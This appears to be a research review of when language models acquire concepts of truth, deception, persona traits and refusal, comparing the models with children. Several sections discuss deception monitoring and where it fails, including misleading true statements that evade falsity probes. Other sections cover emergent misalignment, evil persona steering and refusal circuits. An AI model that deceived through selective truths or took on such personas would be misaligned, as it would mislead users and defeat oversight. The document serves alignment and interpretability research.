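Probes can detect moral vocabulary much earlier in training than they can detect truth. OLMo-2 1B and Pythia both process about 2 million tokens per step, so their steps are roughly comparable. At step 1,000, probes could already detect morally loaded words in OLMo-2, while the truth probe in Pythia still performed at chance. The models and tests differ, but a gap in this direction makes sense because a model can't represent "France, Rome" as wrong until it has learned where Paris is.

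### "True", "know" and "lie" in children

Young children also have trouble using the information that a statement is false. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, told 13 two-year-olds that a coin was in one of two boxes. When the experimenter said that the coin was not in the red box, 11 chose the other box. In another round, a puppet said that the coin was in the white box and the experimenter added that this was not true. Ten of the children chose the white box anyway.

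Two-year-olds may not know the word "true". In a study by Mascaro and Morin, children could treat statements and beliefs as false by age three, and four-year-olds could work out what follows if the statement "it is not true" is itself not true. Yet three-year-olds in other experiments kept believing a puppet or person who had misled them up to ten times in a row. Mascaro and Morin suggest that young children have the concept of falsity but are too trusting to apply it.

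The three-year-olds are a little like the small transformer after memorisation, which predicted a correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. Neither uses an error as evidence about what comes next from the same source. But the transformer had no readable truth signal at that stage, whereas the three-year-olds can recognise a falsehood in other tests.

"Know" and "think" also convey the speaker's state of mind. In an experiment that Chris Moore and colleagues published in 1989, one puppet said it knew where an object was and another said it thought the object was somewhere else. Four-year-olds tended to follow the puppet that said it knew, while three-year-olds showed no clear preference. A child can therefore say both words without using the difference in certainty between them.

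"Lie" is harder still, because adults normally use it only when the speaker means to deceive. Jean Piaget reported in 1932 that young children often call honest mistakes lies. In 1984, Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner found that many young children said a misinformed speaker had lied. The children considered the speaker's good intentions when making moral judgments, but not when deciding whether the word "lie" applied.

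Children's answers also depend on how adults ask the question. When Michael Siegal and Candida Peterson later told four-year-olds stories about spoiled food and asked whether a speaker had lied or made a mistake, many could tell the two apart. Children do tend to call mistakes lies, but this may be partly because they aren't offered a better word.

Children's judgments of truth can also depend on the purpose of a statement. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports that Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more likely to accept an untrue statement as true if it was meant to benefit both sides. The five-year-olds identified untrue statements more precisely than the four-year-olds.

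### False or deceptive

*Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* separates three things that often occur together in a lie: the claim is false, the speaker means to deceive, and someone may come to harm. Saying that dirty water is clean can make someone ill even if the speaker believes the claim. A probe trained on ordinary lies and honest truths could learn to detect any one of the three and still score perfectly on similar examples.

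Suppose researchers want to detect deception, but the probe has learned falsity. It would go wrong on the two kinds of statement missing from its training data:

| Statement | True or false | Meant to deceive | Alarm from a falsity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | True | No | No |
| Honest mistake | False | No | Yes |
| Ordinary lie | False | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | True | Yes | No |

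The second row shows the mistake a child makes when calling an error a lie. The mistake in the fourth row is more serious for a monitor, because a model could deceive its users by choosing which true things to mention.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, "false" means that a statement conflicts with what the model has memorised. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for this conflict would not flag the model's error but would flag a user who correctly says Canberra. Applied to a model's own statements, such a probe comes closer to detecting when the model contradicts what it has learned, which is part of lying, than to detecting factual errors. But it would also flag the model for writing fiction or quoting someone who is wrong, and it would miss statements that are true but misleading.

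Researchers could check whether a probe has learned to detect deception or only falsity by testing it on honest mistakes and misleading truths at each checkpoint. If it classified these correctly only late in training, then the checkpoint where it first detected ordinary lies would show when the model acquired a concept of falsity, but would be weak evidence of when it acquired a concept of deception.

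## Character traits and refusal, before and after post-training

Probes for lies test a property of a statement, but developers also need to know about tendencies in the model's behaviour, such as whether it flatters its users or helps people do harm. A base model has no single character, because it has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2026 that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects one of them as the assistant. If so, a model should encode traits such as cruelty and flattery well before post-training.

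### How to extract a persona vector

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. At each one they tried to extract persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. The traits were evil, impoliteness, humour, and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

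To get a vector for evil, they gave the model one of two kinds of description of a man called Alex. In one kind he sets out to make others suffer, and in the other he has strong ethical principles. The model then continued a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations, at one layer, for the evil continuations and the ethical ones:

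$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

To test the vector, they added it to the activations at that layer while the model wrote about new situations:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the steering. If $\mu$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.1, each activation moves by 5 in the direction of the trait. Scaling by $\mu$ keeps the steering comparable between checkpoints, whose activations differ in length.

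The effect of steering is the rise in the average trait score. In the finished base model, the standard evil vector raised the average score from 1.6 to about 14. Individual scores varied widely, so steering probably made some continuations very evil and left many others unchanged.

### When the traits appear

Usable trait vectors first appeared within 0.22% of pre-training, at roughly 12 to 13 billion tokens. Before that, no vector could be extracted because the model's continuations were incoherent or did not express the trait. The method therefore gives only the latest possible onset. The model may have represented the trait earlier, somewhat as a child may understand a word before saying it. Twelve billion tokens is early in the model's training, but it is about 300 times as much language as a child hears by age three.

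The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, about as soon as it could be measured, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is simple and common online, while humour requires a finer command of language, but they did not count how often each trait occurs in the training text. They also chose the steering strength separately for each trait, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

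A model's ability to express a requested trait was a poor predictor of how strongly its vector for that trait steered. The share of continuations that expressed the trait generally rose during pre-training, but some vectors from checkpoints with a low share steered as strongly as later ones.

### A direction that works before it settles

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training, though this is far above the 0.012 or so expected by chance in this model. A vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.3 has a component of 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 at right angles to it. It is puzzling that such a vector can steer the model at all, and even more puzzling that it can steer the finished model.

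One possible explanation is that the early vector's component at right angles to the final vector, which has a size of 0.95, has little effect. Bernas and colleagues found that a model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. If those layers barely respond to that component, the early vector acts as a weaker version of the final one. This would fit the finding that vectors from later in training generally had larger effects on the post-trained model.

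Many directions may also produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from the finished base model in three ways, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The similarities between these vectors were all below 0.5. Each vector still raised the evil score in the other two formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The vectors emphasised different kinds of evil. Steering with the dialogue vector, for example, produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. So even a single checkpoint has no one "evil direction" that an early vector could match.

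The texts used to compute the vectors also changed, because each checkpoint wrote its own continuations. The share of evil continuations that involved sadism grew early in pre-training, and sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect. Early checkpoints also produced fewer usable continuations, which makes the averages noisier. Some of the vectors' apparent movement may therefore come from changes in what the model wrote rather than in how it encodes evil. Running the same texts through every checkpoint would separate the two effects.

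These vectors were therefore not stable when they first appeared, even though they already affected behaviour. They differed little between neighbouring checkpoints throughout, but small changes can add up, and most of the change came early.

The difference between the early and final directions matters more for monitoring than for steering. If the finished model encodes evil with a component of length 10 along the final direction, a monitor that uses the early direction picks up only 3, while unrelated activity can affect its reading as much as it would with the final direction. A developer could compensate for a weak steering vector by increasing its strength, but amplifying a monitor's signal also amplifies the noise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering but not monitoring.

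### What post-training does to the traits

Vectors from early pre-training could still steer OLMo-3 after every stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, reduced the effect of the impoliteness vectors, probably because the example answers were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors did not fall until preference training, and the final stage, which used rewards, made little further difference.

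Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Results from their second model, Apertus-8B, mostly support this. Its vectors already worked at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, and later vectors again steered the post-trained model better. The vectors also changed less than OLMo-3's, as expected given the later first checkpoint. Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3.

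The exception was evil, for which vectors taken before Apertus had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model. Post-training weakened the other traits less in Apertus than in OLMo-3. An early direction can therefore lose its effect, and this happened with a trait that developers would especially want to track.

### Whether refusal is new

Refusal is a better candidate for something post-training creates, because developers explicitly train assistants to turn down harmful requests. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared a set of moral directions in OLMo-3 7B with a refusal direction, which comes from contrasting requests the model refuses with requests it answers.

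The moral directions formed during pre-training. Their similarity to the final base model's directions was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages barely changed them. The base model also had a weak refusal direction, which settled late in pre-training. Its similarity to the assistant's refusal direction was only 0.155, but that is above 0.070, the upper end of what chance would produce given how activations vary in this model.

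Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.155 for refusal with the 0.999 for morality, which exaggerates the contrast because the 0.999 covers pre-training alone. The comparable figure for morality is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also supports a large change in refusal. It reports that a direction with a clear effect on refusal was absent from an OLMo base model, present after supervised fine-tuning, and closely aligned with its final form from then on. But the persona vectors show that two very different directions can have the same effect. Steering the assistant with the base model's refusal direction would test whether the 0.155 reflects a new mechanism.

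The assistant's refusals also seem to depend on a narrower range of moral content than its moral judgments do. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how much the model's response changed. Copying more of the moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what copying a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. This detailed test covered only OLMo-3, but in a simpler comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals depended on broader moral content. A developer who finds a stable moral concept in a base model therefore can't assume that the assistant's refusals will depend on it.

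### How refusal circuits drift

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for refusal in neurons, the individual units within a layer, and found more of it in base models. They searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. In simplified form, the search gives each neuron a value $m_i$ of 1 if it belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, and minimises

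$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(m) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(1-m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The $\alpha$ term is small when the model refuses harmful requests using only the circuit, and the $\beta$ term is small when the model complies with them using only the remaining neurons. The $\lambda$ term keeps the circuit small. The model's weights don't change during the search.

Before any post-training, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests, respectively. A circuit containing less than 1% of each model's neurons refused all of them, and the model without that circuit refused none. These requests had not been used to find the circuits, so the result was not just memorisation of the search examples. But a circuit that refused every request, harmful or harmless, would also have scored 100% on this set. Selecting neurons for refusal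 can also assemble a refusing network from parts that the whole model uses differently. Removing the circuit is a better test of whether the whole model uses it to refuse, and this reduced refusals far more than removing the same number of random neurons.

Yu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on examples of refusals and extracted the circuit again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured the overlap between circuits $A$ and $B$ as the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either:

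$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Neurons shared, if each circuit has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints, start of safety training | 0.98 | 990 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints, after 20 checkpoints | 0.78 | 876 |
| Base model and checkpoints after several steps | about 0.60 | 750 |
| Separate searches at the same checkpoint | 0.26 | 413 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that refusal circuits drift gradually during safety training, but the last row makes that hard to establish. If separate searches of the same model find circuits that share so few neurons, many different circuits can produce refusals, and the search may move from one to another even if the model stays the same. Repeating the chain of 20 searches on a single unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the drift comes from the search.

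The circuits seem to matter for learning to refuse. When Yu and colleagues limited safety training to the neurons in the base model's circuit, Llama-3-8B complied with 5% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 20% when they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's finding, because post-training could strengthen neurons that already contribute to refusal while giving the resulting activations a largely new direction. No one has yet measured both effects in the same model.

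### Narrow training with broad effects

Post-training can also bring out unwanted characters. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this by training on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, with 6,000 examples per subject. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

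To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features before and after it. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on 44 test questions and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

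Wang and colleagues think that the model learns such characters in pre-training. A villain is likely to give bad advice, so making the model more like a villain is an easy way to reduce the error on the fine-tuning examples, but the model also picks up the villain's other behaviour. This resembles the network that briefly predicts that salmon can fly, since both learners fit their training data better by using a category that is too broad.

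The feature also gave an early warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas malicious answers appeared only once the share reached between 25% and 75%. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code was enough to bring the misaligned answers down to 0.1%.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuned models. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.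 The search shows what the features respond to, but not whether such stories created them. To find out, researchers would have to follow the features through pre-training, or remove the stories and train again.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the representations that keep characters apart. It reports that misaligned models answering questionnaires in character chose more extreme ratings and varied more when asked the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the differences between characters also took up fewer dimensions. Fine-tuning could both damage these representations and make one character too active. The quick recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment fits better with an overactive character, because lost distinctions would probably take longer to rebuild.

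### Putting values into pre-training

If post-training draws on characters from pre-training, developers could try to put better ones in the pre-training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text that differed only in what it included about AI. For two models, they added invented documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly, making up about 1% of the total. They gave each base model scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option.

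| Training text | Misaligned choices, topics in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, and choosing between two written options is a much easier test than behaving well during a long task.

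The examples also worked when added late. Tice and colleagues trained another model with the examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with the examples throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for starting early. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, evaluating the content against a written set of values. Their main models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pre-training and another only in the final stage, but both learned from the same comments and documents. All the models then had the same post-training.

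On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added comments, the model given the comments early chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model given them late. For models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Adding the comments late was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests.

The early advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training answers written in the same voice as the comments. The shared voice connected the assistant to the character from pre-training, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the written values. The early model still cited those articles 21% as often as usual, while a model without the comments never cited them.

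Differences in training could explain why the two studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in general, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments were written in the assistant's own voice, and only Minder and colleagues matched post-training to that voice. Chance could also account for some of the disagreement, because neither team repeated its main training runs with different random starts. Model size can't easily explain it, because Tice and colleagues' model was the larger one.

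Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce safety data depends on how the model generates text. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text at first. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added examples of refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers. With ordinary generation, the base models that received this data from 20% or 60% were safest. Starting at 0% worked best with a method that steers the model away from text it predicts to be harmful. Probes separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly in models that received the safety data earlier, so the model with the clearest separation did not always behave most safely. Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate.

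Only two of these papers compare timing in models with timing in living learners, and they do so briefly. Minder and colleagues say their results might resemble critical periods in vision, when experience has effects that later experience can't easily replace. Sam and colleagues note that people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. Neither paper tests its comparison. Tice and colleagues' success with late examples counts against a strict critical period for this kind of learning.

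### Whether the values last

Values learned early can survive some further training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them scored lower on the tests of values, but the models with early comments stayed ahead. Refusal was more fragile, with compliance on one set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented both the drop in values scores and the rise in compliance.

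Training that conflicts with the values is a harder test. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with roughly 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for sending out trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

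This experiment added the values after ordinary pre-training, so it doesn't show whether values present from the start would have held up better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from training at the same stage. The researchers taught models that unsafe behaviour belonged only in contexts marked by a new word, then fine-tuned them on harmful advice with that word present. Without the word, a 120-billion-weight model gave harmful advice about 30 percentage points less often than one without this preparation. The benefit did not carry over reliably to 30-billion-weight and 550-billion-weight models, and a plain instruction during fine-tuning worked at least as well against misalignment.

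Baines and colleagues' two charter models were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could describe the rules and endorsed them about equally often, although one now usually chose profit. A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change, and a probe for knowledge of the charter might not have detected it either.

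## Predicting when a concept will be stable and legible

Developers who can't rely on a model's own account of its values need an internal test, such as a probe. They would also like to know in advance at which checkpoints they can trust the probes. They can predict this only if concepts form in much the same way in each training run.

### What repeats from run to run

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) trained five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights and different orderings of the training text. It measured each model's surprisal for the same million tokens in context at each of 222 checkpoints. For a typical token, the smoothed surprisal curve from one run was closer to that token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves.

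Some curves fall, rise and fall again. Chang and colleagues call the rises forgetting, and score each token by adding up its rises:

$$F = \sum_k \left(\text{peak}_k - \text{preceding low point}_k\right)$$

A token whose surprisal falls from 15.6 (random guessing) to 6, rises to 9 and then falls to 4 has a forgetting score of 3, from the rise between 6 and 9. The scores correlated at 0.79 between runs, so the models tended to forget the same tokens. It is much easier to predict when a model will learn a token than whether it will later forget it. Frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned a token, but only 8% of the variation in forgetting. Adding the token's probability after the four preceding tokens raised the 8% to 23%.

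Each of the five runs used a different order of text, so a sudden change at the same step in all of them can't come from a particular passage. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning becomes possible only after earlier learning. That is plausible, but under the singular-value account, a weak distinction can also appear late and suddenly without depending on any other.

Much of what different models learn in common may be simple statistics. In one set of models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on the same text, the predictions of three types of network correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. Across all their models, word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity to the surrounding words explained up to 98% of the variation in predictions. Models may learn a concept like harm less consistently than they learn these statistics.

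Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained from different random seeds first became more alike, then less alike, and finally more alike again. The smallest models never completed the last phase. Common words and function words converged faster and more reliably than rare words and content words. Trott suggests that the models agree early because they all learn the same simple statistics, then diverge because they generalise in different ways.

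*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of repeated runs, with ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes' performance curves correlated at 0.99 on average between model sizes, although any curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly.

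Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in error. Statistics of their weights looked unusual long before their test scores fell, but predicting final performance reliably still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point a developer would have paid for most of the run.

### A regular order with irregular dates

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which models learn tasks across different training texts and model sizes. They gave 91 short tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it, to ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model scored at least 80%. The order correlated at 0.81 on average between pairs of models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93.

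The agreement dropped substantially when the cutoff was a share of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach half of its best score and still be bad at the task. The age-of-acquisition rule for words has the same weakness. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that were improbable in context and had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 96% of them, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

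Liu and colleagues used roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion training tokens. Probes can detect morally loaded words after about 2 billion tokens, and the first persona vectors work after about 12 billion, so checkpoints this far apart can't show the order in which such early concepts form.

The exact timing is less regular. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Models of the same size learned to do this at very different training steps, and some smaller ones never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

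Baherwani and colleagues also copied attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the one before it. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the main obstacle was learning which earlier tokens to draw on. A concept that depends on combining distant words might therefore appear at less predictable times than one that depends on single words.

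These findings are compatible with a regular order of learning. If one task usually takes ten times as long to learn as another, the time each takes can vary a lot without reversing their order. But two concepts that normally form at about the same time could easily swap places.

### Forecasting from an earlier sign

A developer could also watch for an early sign in the current run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with small transformers trained on an invented language. These models needed a component that attends to the preceding token before they could continue a repeated sequence. In 30 models that differed only in their random starts, the component passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps (about 15% of the run) before the ability appeared. A rule based on the training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

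The warning time changed with the training settings, but its proportion stayed similar. Across 80 runs, the relation was roughly

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \, t_{\text{sign}}$$

If the sign appears at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,950. Howe fixed this rule before testing it on five runs with a new learning rate. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all five.

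The sign can also be misleading. Howe built a second language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for another reason, then removed the repetition that the models needed to learn the ability. The component still formed in all ten models, each a false alarm. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time eliminated the false alarms. Forecasting deception this way would require knowing what has to form before it and testing the sign on models that never acquire the concept, and nobody has done either.

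Probe results might be a more general early sign. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, for all eight of its tasks, a probe could extract the correct answer from the activations before the model could produce it. But information that a probe can read may never affect the output, so this sign could also produce false alarms. Early behaviour can mislead too. He and colleagues warn that comparing two training recipes at an early checkpoint can favour the one whose output layer learns faster, even if both models end up equally good.

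Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of combined tasks, such as translating a word and then capitalising it, from tasks that produced similar activations. Their predictions explained roughly 68% to 84% of the variation. However, they computed those activations only from examples the model had answered correctly, so the method can't forecast a skill the model doesn't yet have.

### Four possible predictors

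Frequency is the best-tested predictor of when a model will learn something. Researchers have tested other predictors less thoroughly and in different kinds of learner.

| Predictor | Language models | Children | Toy networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Predicts the order of words well | Helps once other word properties are taken into account | Common endings come first |
| How well vocabulary alone separates the examples | Matches the order of four sets of sentences in one model | No direct test | No direct test |
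| Strength of the distinction in the data | Not measured in a large model | Not measured, though the broad-to-fine order fits | Predicts timing in linear networks and order in small transformers |
| Dependence on simpler concepts | Combined tasks usually come after their parts | Indirect evidence, such as the shape-bias training | Facts come before truth, and preceding-token attention before copying |

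The evidence that vocabulary matters comes from Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes succeeded earliest on the sentences that word counts could classify best. The order matched across all four sets of sentences, which has a 1 in 24 (about 4%) chance of happening by luck. Vocabulary also seemed to affect how quickly accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped within about 1,000 steps for morally loaded words and sentiment, but rose over several thousand steps for syntax and for moral meanings that depend on combining words.

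Liu and colleagues found that models learned combined tasks no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three, before both. Even the 54 cases don't prove that learning a combined task depends on learning its parts, because a combined task is usually harder and would tend to be learned later anyway.

A better test is to change when the simpler skill forms. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted when a model developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and confirmed that this led to a later jump in grammatical ability. The same approach could show whether a model needs a concept of truth before it can form one of deception.

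### A checklist for stability

Five checks would show whether a concept's direction, readability and effect on behaviour hold steady during pre-training and afterwards.

1. **Does the direction stay close to later ones?** Researchers should compare directions from the same texts at every checkpoint. In van der Wal and colleagues' models, the angle between probes from successive checkpoints grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees. Small turns can add up. Ten turns of 20 degrees in unrelated directions would leave a cosine similarity of only 0.54 with the starting direction.

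2. **Does an old probe work on a later checkpoint?** The probe has to be the original one, not one retrained for the later checkpoint. Bernas and colleagues tested a more forgiving kind of transfer, in which they learned a translation from an earlier checkpoint's components to the final model's. Replacing the final model's activations with the translated ones typically cost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Useful information can therefore carry over even when an old probe would need such a translation to read it.

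3. **Does the probe withstand noise?** Researchers need to rescale the activations first. In Reblitz-Richardson's test of moral meanings that depend on combining words, resistance to noise fell by about half between steps 5,000 and 36,000, and repeating the test with four splits of the data gave the same pattern. Most of that decline still disappeared after rescaling.

4. **Does changing the concept change behaviour?** The comparison should be with an equally large change in a random direction. Trott describes a related experiment on attention heads, the components that carry information between words, which seemed to help models distinguish "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb". Disabling them had no effect at early checkpoints and impaired the distinction once the model had learned it. The effect was smaller in larger models, where other heads could do the same job, so a weak effect doesn't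 prove that a concept is unused.

5. **Does all this survive post-training?** The early persona vectors for evil still worked in OLMo-3's assistant but had almost no effect in Apertus's, so developers have to repeat the checks on the assistant itself.

Late in pre-training, the first check can wrongly suggest that a concept is stable. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angles between probes roughly followed the learning rate, which developers lower during training. A direction may therefore stop changing because the updates have become small, and change again if a later stage uses larger ones.

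Researchers can misjudge a concept's stability if they compare concepts only with one another. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the arrangement of six moral directions settled by about step 2,000, while probe accuracy kept improving until about step 25,000. But the angles between directions can stay the same while the whole set rotates, and a probe trained at an earlier step would then fail.

Passing the checks at several checkpoints in a row doesn't guarantee that a concept will last. Howe found that late in training, Pythia-70m partly lost its mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, and its score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. During training, developers can predict that a concept will be stable, but they can confirm it only in hindsight.

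### Predicting a concept of deceiving a user

To recognise that a speaker is deceiving a user, a model has to represent what is true, what the user will come to believe, and whether the speaker intends the user to believe something false. If a concept usually forms after its parts, a probe for deception should succeed later in training than a probe for truth. The evidence supports only some of the steps involved.

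| Predicted step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "betrayed" become readable first | Supported | Probes detected morally loaded words by step 1,000 in OLMo-2 1B |
| Moral differences that depend on context follow | Supported in one model | Transfer between kinds of sentence rose until about step 9,000 |
| Truth becomes readable as the model learns facts | Partly supported | Clear in small transformers, but the two overlap in Pythia-6.9B |
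| The model separates lies from honest mistakes later | Conjectural | Young children often call mistakes lies, but nobody has tested this across checkpoints |
| Misleading true statements come last | Conjectural | They require attention to the listener's belief as well as to the facts |
| The same direction detects deception by the assistant itself | Conjectural | A model may represent lies in stories differently from its own |
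| Post-training turns the direction | Conjectural for deception | Fine-tuning turned moral directions in OLMo-3 by about 40 degrees |

The prediction also gives developers a reason to distrust a deception probe that scores well at step 1,000, when a truth probe still performs at chance. The deception probe has probably learned vocabulary rather than the concept. This is a warning sign rather than proof, because of the inversions that Liu and colleagues found.

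A moral probe can't replace a deception probe. Reblitz-Richardson pairs a sentence about lying to protect a brother with one about lying to humiliate him. A moral probe should separate the two, but a deception probe should respond to both. A monitor built on the moral probe could therefore miss an assistant that deceives a user for what it represents as the user's own good.

Developers could test the conjectural steps by running examples of honest truths, honest mistakes, lies and misleading truths through every checkpoint. The examples would use the same facts and similar wording, and some would have the assistant as the speaker. To check whether the order of the steps is reliable, developers would need to repeat the experiment on models with different random initializations.

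### Whether children are a useful guide

The strongest reason to look at children is that psychologists have spent decades on the same measurement problems. They had to rule out simpler explanations for infants' apparent understanding of words, and they learned from records of overextension to distinguish a child's first use of a word from mastery of it. Trott similarly argues for following models through development, because the order in which abilities appear can help explain how they arise.

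Research on children's word learning can help machine learning researchers test for specific errors. For example, a child who calls an honest mistake a lie suggests a test that a researcher with only a set of lies and truths might not think of. This research is less necessary for general controls. Hewitt and Liang's control task deals with probes that memorise, without any reference to infants.

Children's word learning is a poor guide to when, or in what order, a language model will acquire concepts. Models and children receive different amounts and kinds of input, and even models trained on speech to children did not learn words in a childlike order. The fact that children acquire "lie" after "know" is therefore not enough reason to expect a model to do the same.

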